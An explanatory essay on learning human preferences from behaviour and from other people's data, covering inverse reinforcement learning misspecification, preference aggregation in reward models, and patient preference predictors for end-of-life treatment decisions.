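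Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who blamed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. The observer could tell these explanations apart by asking the student at the start how long the paper would take. For Alice, the observer could offer a deposit that she loses if she finishes late. People who accept such an offer probably care about finishing.

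### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both people's biases and their values, however much data an observer has. They call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour regardless.

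Ana's walks, for example, fit all of these accounts:

- she likes walking and is good at choosing what she likes;
- she hates walking and reliably chooses what she hates;
- she wants nothing at all and walks automatically.

Each account predicts every step she takes, so watching her for longer or in more places won't rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does on her behalf, some reward function makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

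Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and argue that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. The explanation in which Ana hates walking is about as short as the one in which she likes it, because the program only has to reverse two signs. The explanation in which she wants nothing is among the shortest, since it needs little beyond a description of her behaviour.

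A realistic account would probably be longer, because it would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

Data from other people can't show whether a choice reflects someone's values or a mistake, just as more sales records couldn't show whether shoppers wanted the anchovies they took. The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The principle of charity is one such assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share assumptions like these, because people routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree.

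Asking Ana what she wants is usually sensible, but the observer must still assume that she means what she says. No record of behaviour can test all these assumptions at once. The observer can at least state them and check whether the conclusion about Ana still holds when they are changed within reason.

### When a nearly correct model gives a wrong answer

Since some assumption is unavoidable, it matters how accurate it has to be. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up the problem mathematically. A person's true reward function R* produces behaviour through some real process g. The observer assumes a process f, and looks for a reward function R that satisfies

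f(R) = g(R*).

This describes what happens with unlimited data, when the observer knows the behaviour exactly. So if f differs from g, R may differ from R*, and more data won't correct the error. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded that very mild mistakes in the model of choice can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

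Suppose Ana values a cure for her back pain at 10 points and each of three small comforts at 2. The observer asks her to choose between each of these and nothing, and fits the Bradley-Terry rule to her answers. But in one comparison out of 100, her attention lapses and she answers at random, so she picks the cure 99.5% of the time instead of the 99.995% the rule predicts. An observer who doesn't allow for lapses will infer that the cure is worth only 5.3 points. The estimate for each comfort hardly changes, at 1.96, so the three together appear to be worth 5.9, and the observer would give Ana the comforts instead of the cure.

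If everybody's attention lapses this often, a million people's answers would lead to the same mistake. Asking Ana one new question, whether she would choose the cure over all three comforts, would expose it. The observer's estimates predict that she would choose the cure about 35% of the time, but she would choose it about 98% of the time.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that tiny biases can cause very large errors, but only by constructing biases that affect exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under further assumptions, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most

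(2/c) · D,

where D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones, and c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. Improving the model of choice then lowers the limit on the error. In the back-pain example, c is tiny, because Ana picks the cure almost every time whether it is worth 8 points or 12. The formula therefore permits a large error even though D is small.

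Hong and colleagues also ran tests. In one, ten people tried to land a simulated spacecraft, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers gradually replaced the assumption of near-perfect play with a model of how these people actually played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the algorithm had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

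Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also criticise its measure of distance, because opposite reward functions can count as close if all the rewards are small. The two groups agree that a wrong model of choice can be harmful, but disagree about how reassuring the bound is.

### How people who make different mistakes can help

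Pooling can correct some errors that not everyone makes. Suppose the bus takes 20 minutes, but many people think it takes 40. On streets with a live timetable, where people know the real time, 40% of commuters walk, compared with 70% on streets without one. Ana walks, and her street has no timetable. Her own record can't show whether she would still walk if she knew how fast the bus was. But if people on both kinds of street have the same tastes, and the correct information never makes anyone start walking, there is a 40/70, or 57%, chance that she would still walk.

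The first of these conditions could easily fail, since people who like buses may move to streets with good stops. The council could test it by putting up timetables in randomly chosen streets.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases more generally, by using behaviour on many tasks to infer how a demonstrator turns wants into actions. They had to assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption because people's biases may differ between tasks. This assumption isn't enough on its own, since someone who maximizes a reward behaves just like someone who minimizes its opposite. The researchers therefore also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the demonstrator wants on some of the tasks.

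The tests used simulated demonstrators on small grids, where some squares carried rewards and others penalties. Some demonstrators chose perfectly, while others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, overconfident or underconfident. Each kind also had a version that made random errors. A machine then planned its own route using the inferred rewards. The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward it earned, averaged over all the demonstrators:

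| How the algorithm modelled the demonstrator's choices | Share of the maximum reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumed the usual exponential rule | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from near-perfect choice | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither extra assumption | 2.6% |

The last version recovered almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, but it best predicted what they would do. On new grids it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-perfect choice. Predicting someone's behaviour accurately is therefore weak evidence of understanding their values.

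Learning the bias also introduced error, because a neural network had to approximate the demonstrator's planning. With a perfect demonstrator, an exact planning model recovered 98% of the reward, while the two successful learning methods recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit, and recommended combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases. Their method also learned one way of planning at a time. To use it on a crowd, the observer would have to assume that people plan alike, or learn how their planning varies.

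A bias can help an observer learn a person's preferences if the observer understands the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person would stay away whichever reward they preferred, so their choice would not reveal their preference. An optimist would take the risk and head for the preferred reward, so an observer who knows they are an optimist can tell which one they prefer.

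### When two explanations always coincide

An observer can also attribute people's choices to a feature that only happens to accompany the one they want. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. By coincidence, all these doctors specialise in family medicine. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants family doctors, and recommend one who doesn't explain the options.

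The benchmark tests whether language models attribute a user's choices to a value or to a surface feature. Each test shows a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, in which the value and the surface feature always appear together. For instance, the user might repeatedly choose an AI system that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model must then predict the user's choice when the writing styles are swapped, so that the system that avoids harm writes informally.

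Nine models gave more than 100,000 usable answers and followed the value 30% of the time on average. Every model followed it less than half the time. The number of examples made almost no difference. Models followed the value in 31% of tests with the shortest lists and 30% with the longest. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

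The user's choices fit both explanations equally well, so following the surface feature isn't always a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this and note that such perfect coincidences may be rare outside an experiment. But a model with no preference between the explanations would have scored 50%, so a score of 30% shows that the model tends to favour the surface feature. An assistant with this tendency could misread many users in the same way.

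More choices with the same coincidence wouldn't help, even if they came from a million patients. But if patients follow their real reason 85% of the time, a single choice between a family doctor who explains little and a surgeon who explains a lot would raise an observer's confidence in the reason it supports from 50% to 85%. A second choice that agreed would raise it to 97%.

Other people's data become useful when the coincidence doesn't hold everywhere. In another town, many surgeons may also explain things well. If most patients there choose doctors who explain, whatever the specialty, the observer has some reason to think that Ana does too. Before relying on the pooled data, it is worth checking how often the two features occur separately in it.

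### A glimpse of many lives or a long look at one

Companies often have brief records of many people but few complete records of anyone. Suppose a website records 1,000 people once each, and 200 of them are studying. Perhaps 200 people love studying and do it every day, which would mean that people differ in what they want. Or perhaps all 1,000 are preparing for an exam and each studies one day in five, which would mean that they have the same goal and the website recorded them on different days.

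Observing the same people again would show which explanation is true. Observing another thousand strangers once each wouldn't, because the expected number studying is 200 either way. Under the first explanation, 200 of the original thousand would be studying both times. Under the second, only about 40 would, if people choose their days independently. The second observation should come long enough after the first for people to have moved on to another part of their plan.

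Steinhardt and Evans point out that economists face the same difficulty with opinion polls. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points between polls of different people, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away from her.

Even a long record can mislead an observer who judges explanations only by how many actions they predict. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A theory that includes the real goal could be right every day, but small mistakes in its details may bring it below 99%, and the observer would then choose the wrong theory.

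One suggestion is to give more weight to predictions that depend closely on what the person wants. The observer should ask what happens on day 100, or whether the person would continue if someone cancelled the goal. Online records often lack this evidence. For example, a company may see a student reading course notes every evening but never see the exam, or the internship the student wanted the grade for.

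### Differences that disappear when data are merged

Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as the identity of the person choosing, their income or the day of the week. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's feedback teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which hardly matters to most users but greatly harms those who need it.

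Suppose 80% of users have high incomes. Other advice is worth 1 point to each of them, and information about the grant is worth nothing. For the 20% with low incomes, the information is worth 20 points and the other advice nothing. Averaged over all users, the information is worth 4 points and the other advice 0.8. But everyone makes the same number of comparisons, so 80% of the comparisons favour the other advice, and a Bradley-Terry model gives it a score about 1.4 higher. If the information were worth 2,000 points to low-income users, they would make the same choices and the model's scores would not change.

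Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda count if people compare every pair of options equally often and there is enough data. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this rule can reject an option that would beat every other option head-to-head.

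For example, suppose 60% of users rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other replies 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, for an average of 70%, so the model puts B first even though most users prefer A. If the developer had left out C, the model would have put A first. A score that appears to describe what users want can therefore depend on which other replies the developer included.

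Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and C's would rise to 50%. A would then rank first, as the 60% wanted, but the data would be wrong about their views of B and C. An observer who used these data as a prior for Ana would start with the same error.

If the data records who made each comparison, a personalized model can separate users who disagree. When that information is missing, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested this on data in which some raters judged replies by how helpful they were and others by how well they avoided harm. The method detected the conflict without labels for which standard each rater used. A wide range can also mean that individual raters are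 inconsistent, which would show up if they were asked to make the same comparison more than once.

### People missing from the pool

The college assistant at least had some low-income users, but other pools leave out whole groups. Steinhardt and Evans note that data from websites can't reveal the values of people who rarely use a computer and contain little about preferences for physical activities.

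Suppose Ana belongs to a group missing from the pool, whose average weight on some value is 3 points above the pool's, and that people vary within each group with a variance of 1. With two answers from her and the same noise as before, partial pooling gives two-thirds of the weight to the pool's average. The expected squared error is about 4.7, compared with 2 from using her answers alone. She is probably past the break-even distance, beyond which pooling does harm. But the observer estimated the between-person variance from people in the pool, so the formula predicts an expected squared error of only 0.67.

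Adding another million people of the same kind would leave her error at 4.7. Ten people from her own group, with two answers each, would reduce it to about 0.8 if the observer used their average instead. When a pool contains some people from a group, but too few, the observer can also give their answers more weight.

It is hard to tell from Ana's answers alone that her group is missing from the pool. If her two answers average 3 points above the pool's mean, that is only 1.7 standard deviations out, and some people in the pool will have given similar answers. If ten people from her group had the same combined average, it would be more than five standard deviations out. The observer can also compare the pool's members with the people the predictions are for, by age, income, disability and anything else likely to matter. Testing predictions on people set aside from the pool won't reveal a missing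 group, because those people come from the same pool, so the observer has to find some members of that group and ask them.

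## May other people's wishes decide for someone who cannot state their own?

Doctors sometimes have to treat a patient who can't speak and has left no instructions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want it to continue. Most people never write an advance directive, which states what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Even when a directive exists, it often doesn't cover the situation that arises.

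When a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for a patient, many countries require them to choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that doctors ought to act on the answer. Other people's data can help answer the factual question, but part of the moral dispute is whether using their data this way is acceptable.

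### How often relatives are right

Researchers usually test surrogates with hypothetical illnesses. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a ventilator, and after a few months recovery looks unlikely. Researchers ask the patient whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped in that state, and separately ask the surrogate to guess the patient's answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time.

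In these studies, surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who hadn't. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review in which the median rate of agreement was 71%, includes two small studies that linked discussion to better predictions. In one of them, surrogates were more accurate if they had listened to the patient discuss values with a member of the research team. Perhaps family conversations rarely cover what a surrogate needs to know.

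Surrogates' mistakes also tend to go in one direction. According to *Preferences for Care at the End of Life*, a summary from the US health agency AHRQ, relatives tend to overestimate how much treatment patients want. Physicians are right about 65% of the time and tend to err toward too little treatment. Consulting three relatives instead of one wouldn't remove the error that relatives share.

A high score can also say little about how well a surrogate knows the patient. A 2013 study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, tested 200 pairs and found 76.5% agreement. But on some questions nearly all the patients gave the same answer. From the study's counts, we can work out how someone who had never met the patients would have done by always guessing the most common answer:

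| The patient's choice | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |

This comparison favours the guesser, because the guesser knows in advance which answer is most common, but majorities this large would probably have been easy to predict. The patients were more divided on a fourth question, about a different kind of trial, and the surrogates did no better than chance on it.

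### What most people want

Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, set out to compare surrogates' predictions with those of a model that predicted the most common answer for every patient. They asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over about four life-sustaining treatments in nine hypothetical illness scenarios, and asked each patient's chosen surrogate to predict the answers. The surrogates were no more accurate than the model.

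Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) followed up with *Predicting Elderly Outpatients’ Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, for which they questioned healthy older people three times over two years. They asked about treatments such as resuscitation and artificial feeding in conditions such as emphysema, Alzheimer's disease, terminal cancer and coma. This time the model was more accurate than the surrogates. It was still more accurate when the researchers added details such as age and gender, but this doesn't show whether those details made it more accurate than the majority preference alone. The majority preference also changed over the two years, always toward refusing treatment, so Houts and colleagues concluded that such a model needs regular updates.

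Shalowitz and his colleagues tried a simpler rule in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). From published polls of Americans, they concluded that most people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. They tested this rule on scenarios from the earlier surrogate studies, where it was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones the researchers had to leave out.

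The rule and the relatives can be equally accurate but wrong about different patients. Suppose each is right 78% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree about roughly two-thirds of patients and be right about 93% of those. When they disagreed, each would be equally likely to be right. In practice their mistakes are probably related, since both can be wrong about an unusual patient. But a rule that is no more accurate than a relative could still help that relative decide how confident to be.

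### Imaginary illnesses and real ones

All these studies treat the patient's answer to a hypothetical question as the truth. People may give the answer they think sounds best, or answer differently when they are really ill. Relatives may also do worse in a real crisis, when they are stressed and have to follow complicated medical facts. The studies grade relatives and rules by the same answers, so the comparison is fair, but neither figure shows how often a real patient would get the treatment they wanted.

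A better test of these predictions is hard to find. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues point out that if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can check the prediction, and that a patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. They suggest studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. A predictor would use only earlier information about each person, and researchers would compare its predictions with the person's answers shortly before losing that ability and, where possible, after recovery.

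Preferences also change without a crisis. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. So a surrogate who accurately remembers what the patient said five years ago may still be wrong.

### Predicting from similar patients

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use the wishes of people who resemble the patient. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the design. A large survey would ask people what treatment they would want in various situations and record facts such as their age, education, religion, health and general attitudes. A statistical model would then estimate the probability that a patient with certain characteristics would want a certain treatment.

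Shalowitz and colleagues had already given the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in his situation, that would be strong evidence that he would too. But even a large survey might include only a few such men, so someone would have to choose a broader group to compare him with.

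The source of the data also matters. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust. Suppose a woman refuses such an order only because she fears that doctors would then neglect her. A predictor trained on medical records could wrongly predict that people like her want resuscitation whatever their condition. A survey that asked people for their reasons could distinguish a fear of neglect from a wish to be resuscitated.

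### Predicting from the patient's own words

In a 2024 paper, Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, propose a personalized version. Developers would further train a large language model on material from one patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what the patient would want. In S's case, her own writing might suggest that she would want further feeding, even if a survey showed that most young women like her would refuse it.

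The researchers argue that, with enough personal material, the patient would not need to resemble anybody else. One of their versions would start from a model trained on population data, which would make it a kind of partial pooling.

Early tests are encouraging but limited. Earp and colleagues' 2026 paper quotes a report on a prototype by Starke and colleagues. The prototype used somewhat different machine-learning methods and reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, which its developers describe as equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. However, those estimates come from studies that asked different questions, and the stroke study shows how much accuracy depends on the questions. To find out what the personal data added, we would need to know how often predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been right on the same questions.

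Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that the personalized predictor (P4) is no use whether or not the patient's messages reveal what the patient would want. If they do, doctors and relatives should read the messages themselves, because the model would strip out the date, the recipient and whether the patient was joking. If the messages reveal nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population while still sounding like the patient. Marchegiani instead proposes software that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and context.

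This argument is strong when the evidence is one clear statement, but weaker when there are many faint clues. Suppose 10% of people would refuse a certain treatment, and a patient has made five separate remarks, each twice as likely to come from someone who would refuse as from someone who would not. Each remark is weak evidence alone, but together they raise the chance that the patient would refuse from 10% to 78%. If software only retrieved the remarks, the relatives would have to combine them, and a model might do that better. But the relatives should be able to see the remarks too, because two of them may repeat the same joke and should not count as separate evidence.

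### A Jehovah's Witness and a blood transfusion

Many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, even life-saving ones, because they believe the Bible forbids them. Suppose Martin, a Witness who would refuse blood, arrives at a hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily. If only 1% of all patients would refuse, a rule that follows the majority would give him a transfusion against his wishes, even though it would be right for the other 99%. Martin is an extreme example of how pooling people's wishes harms someone whose own wishes are unusual. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their rule took no account of religious and cultural groups whose wishes differ from the general public's.

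Defenders of prediction reply that better data can correct this. To see how far that works, suppose that 90% of Witnesses would refuse blood. Suppose also that 60% of the people who would refuse carry a signed card saying so, while only one in 100,000 of everyone else does. These figures are invented, but they show how much each fact could change the prediction:

| What the doctors know | Chance that Martin would refuse |
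| --- | --- |
| Nothing about him | 1% |
| He is a Witness | 90% |
| He carries a card, religion unknown | 99.8% |
| He is a Witness and carries no card | 78% |

The card overrides even a 99% majority, so a prediction from other people's wishes need not outweigh personal evidence. A valid card makes the prediction unnecessary because it records Martin's decision. The choice is harder when doctors know a patient is a Witness but there is no card. If they followed the most likely answer, refusal, they would let some Witnesses die for lack of blood they would have accepted.

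Whether to take that risk depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose it is k times as bad to let someone die who wanted blood as to give blood to someone who would have refused it. If p is the chance that Martin would refuse, the expected harm is p from giving blood and k(1 − p) from withholding it, so doctors should withhold blood only if

p > k/(k + 1).

If there is a 78% chance that Martin would refuse blood, they should give it to him when k is 9, because the threshold for withholding it is then 90%. They should withhold it when k is 2, because the threshold is then 67%. Martin himself might set k below 1 if he thinks a transfusion would make him lose something more important than his life. If a predictor gives only the most likely choice, someone else has to make this judgement.

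### Is a correct guess enough?

Some critics would object even if the predictor were right about Martin. According to Earp and colleagues (2024), Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that respect for a patient's autonomy requires more than an accurate prediction from population data. The strongest version of this argument holds that only the reasons, values and evidence the patient would have considered should count. If Martin refuses blood, he does so because of what he believes God wants, and the percentage of Witnesses who refuse plays no part in his reasoning.

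The strength of this objection depends on which facts the predictor uses. Martin belongs to his congregation because of the same beliefs that lead him to refuse blood, so his membership is evidence of his reasons as well as his choice. His age and insurance status may improve the prediction, but they aren't evidence of his reasons. Another critic, Collin O'Neil, suggests that a prediction should use only information that the patient would consider appropriately connected to their preferences, or at least wouldn't reject. Martin would probably accept the use of his religion but not his insurance status.

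Earp and colleagues reply that critics don't hold relatives to such a standard. If Martin told his sister last week that he would refuse blood, the doctors should listen to her even if she doesn't know why he feels that way. This reply is a good defense of personal evidence but a weaker defense of group statistics, because the sister is passing on Martin's own decision, while the survey records other people's.

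Suppose instead that Martin never discussed blood transfusions with anyone, and his parents, who aren't Witnesses, have to guess what he would want. They might reason lovingly from what he was like before his conversion and agree to a transfusion. If he woke up and learned this, he would have little reason to be glad that they had ignored the figures for Witnesses. Defenders of using such figures can fairly say that matching a patient's wishes is itself a way to respect the patient, and that a relative's guess can also rest on what people in general want.

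But a predictor can make a mistake about Martin that a relative wouldn't. Suppose he left the faith last year and told only his sister, while the hospital's records still list him as a Witness. A predictor relying on those records would recommend letting him die for a belief he had given up. Treating him as a sample of a group would then be factually wrong as well as insulting. The remedy is to look for evidence about Martin before acting, and to use the prediction only if there is none.

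### Who should make the guess?

Patients may also care about how other people reach a decision for them. Martin might want his congregation's elders to have a say, or be horrified that software had searched his emails. The philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that many people have strong preferences about how others predict their wishes, and that a predictor could violate those preferences even when its answer is right.

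Patients differ on whether they want their families to decide for them. Earp and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients would want. But *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (2026) reports that most older Korean and Japanese adults in the studies it covers preferred to leave medical decisions to their families. If a patient has that preference, an accurate prediction of the treatment they want would not give doctors permission to bypass the family.

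For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. Some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities. The other five wouldn't use one, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. A more accurate predictor would not persuade them, since they disagree with the moral claim behind substituted judgment, that surrogates should choose as the patient would have.

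The case for letting a prediction decide is strongest when a patient has left no evidence of their wishes and has nobody to speak for them, because the alternative is a stranger's guess. When there are relatives, the studies support showing them the prediction, but don't show that it should decide in their place. Even if the prediction matched patients' answers slightly more often than relatives did, that would leave open Shalowitz and colleagues' question of whether patients care more about which decision others make for them or about who makes it.

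### A stranger's report of an experience

Other people's data can also help someone who is awake and able to choose. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) asked undergraduates to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Hinterthuer's *Peers Know You Better Than You Do*, some women read a short profile of the man, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. In this experiment, which had 25 participants, the women who had only the other woman's report predicted more accurately.

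A second experiment, with 88 participants, had the same result for people's reactions to being evaluated by a peer. Both the participants and independent judges wrongly expected information about the event to be more useful than another person's reaction to it.

The other woman's report was useful because both women met the same man. It showed whether he was pleasant to talk to, which a profile can't easily do. The participants were also students, who probably had more in common than two people picked at random. The experiments were small and involved minor events, but their results could be clearly checked because each person could say afterwards how she felt.

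These findings show that people can be poor judges of how an experience will feel, but they don't show that strangers know what a person values. A doctor could truthfully tell Martin that nearly everyone feels better after a transfusion. Martin might believe the doctor and still refuse, because his objection is not about how he would feel.

Many medical choices, however, depend on a prediction of how the patient will feel. Someone may say they would rather die than live with a severe disability because they expect to be miserable. Chajewska and Koller noted that people who have lived through an outcome tend to rate it higher than those who have not, so a survey of healthy people could repeat a mistaken prediction that most of them share. What an unconscious patient would have said can therefore conflict with what they might have said if they had known more. A conscious patient can hear from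 people who live with the disability before deciding.

### A first guess that the person can correct

Several authors suggest making the prediction while the patient can still decide. Earp and colleagues (2026) describe a proposal by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style in which a personalized predictor drafts an advance directive and the person approves or changes it. Martin could cross out the consent to a blood transfusion, and S could have settled the question that later divided her family.

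Having Martin read and correct the prediction removes much of the moral objection to using other people's data. The prediction then doesn't replace his reasons, and it doesn't matter much if the first draft treated him as a typical patient. Correcting a list would also be easier than writing one, since most people find it hard to imagine every illness they might have.

The person has to read the draft properly, though. People may sign whatever is in front of them, especially if the subject is unpleasant, and a guess about the average patient would then look like a personal decision. The draft should show how certain each prediction is and where it came from, and include direct questions about choices that are uncertain or would be disastrous to get wrong. Even if 99% of patients accept blood transfusions, it is worth asking Martin, because the question takes a minute and the answer could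 matter more to him than anything else on the form. Since preferences change, someone should ask him again later.

The same approach works for smaller decisions. An assistant that knows most commuters prefer the fastest route can suggest the bus to Ana. If she says she would rather walk, it should believe her, no matter how many other commuters take the bus.
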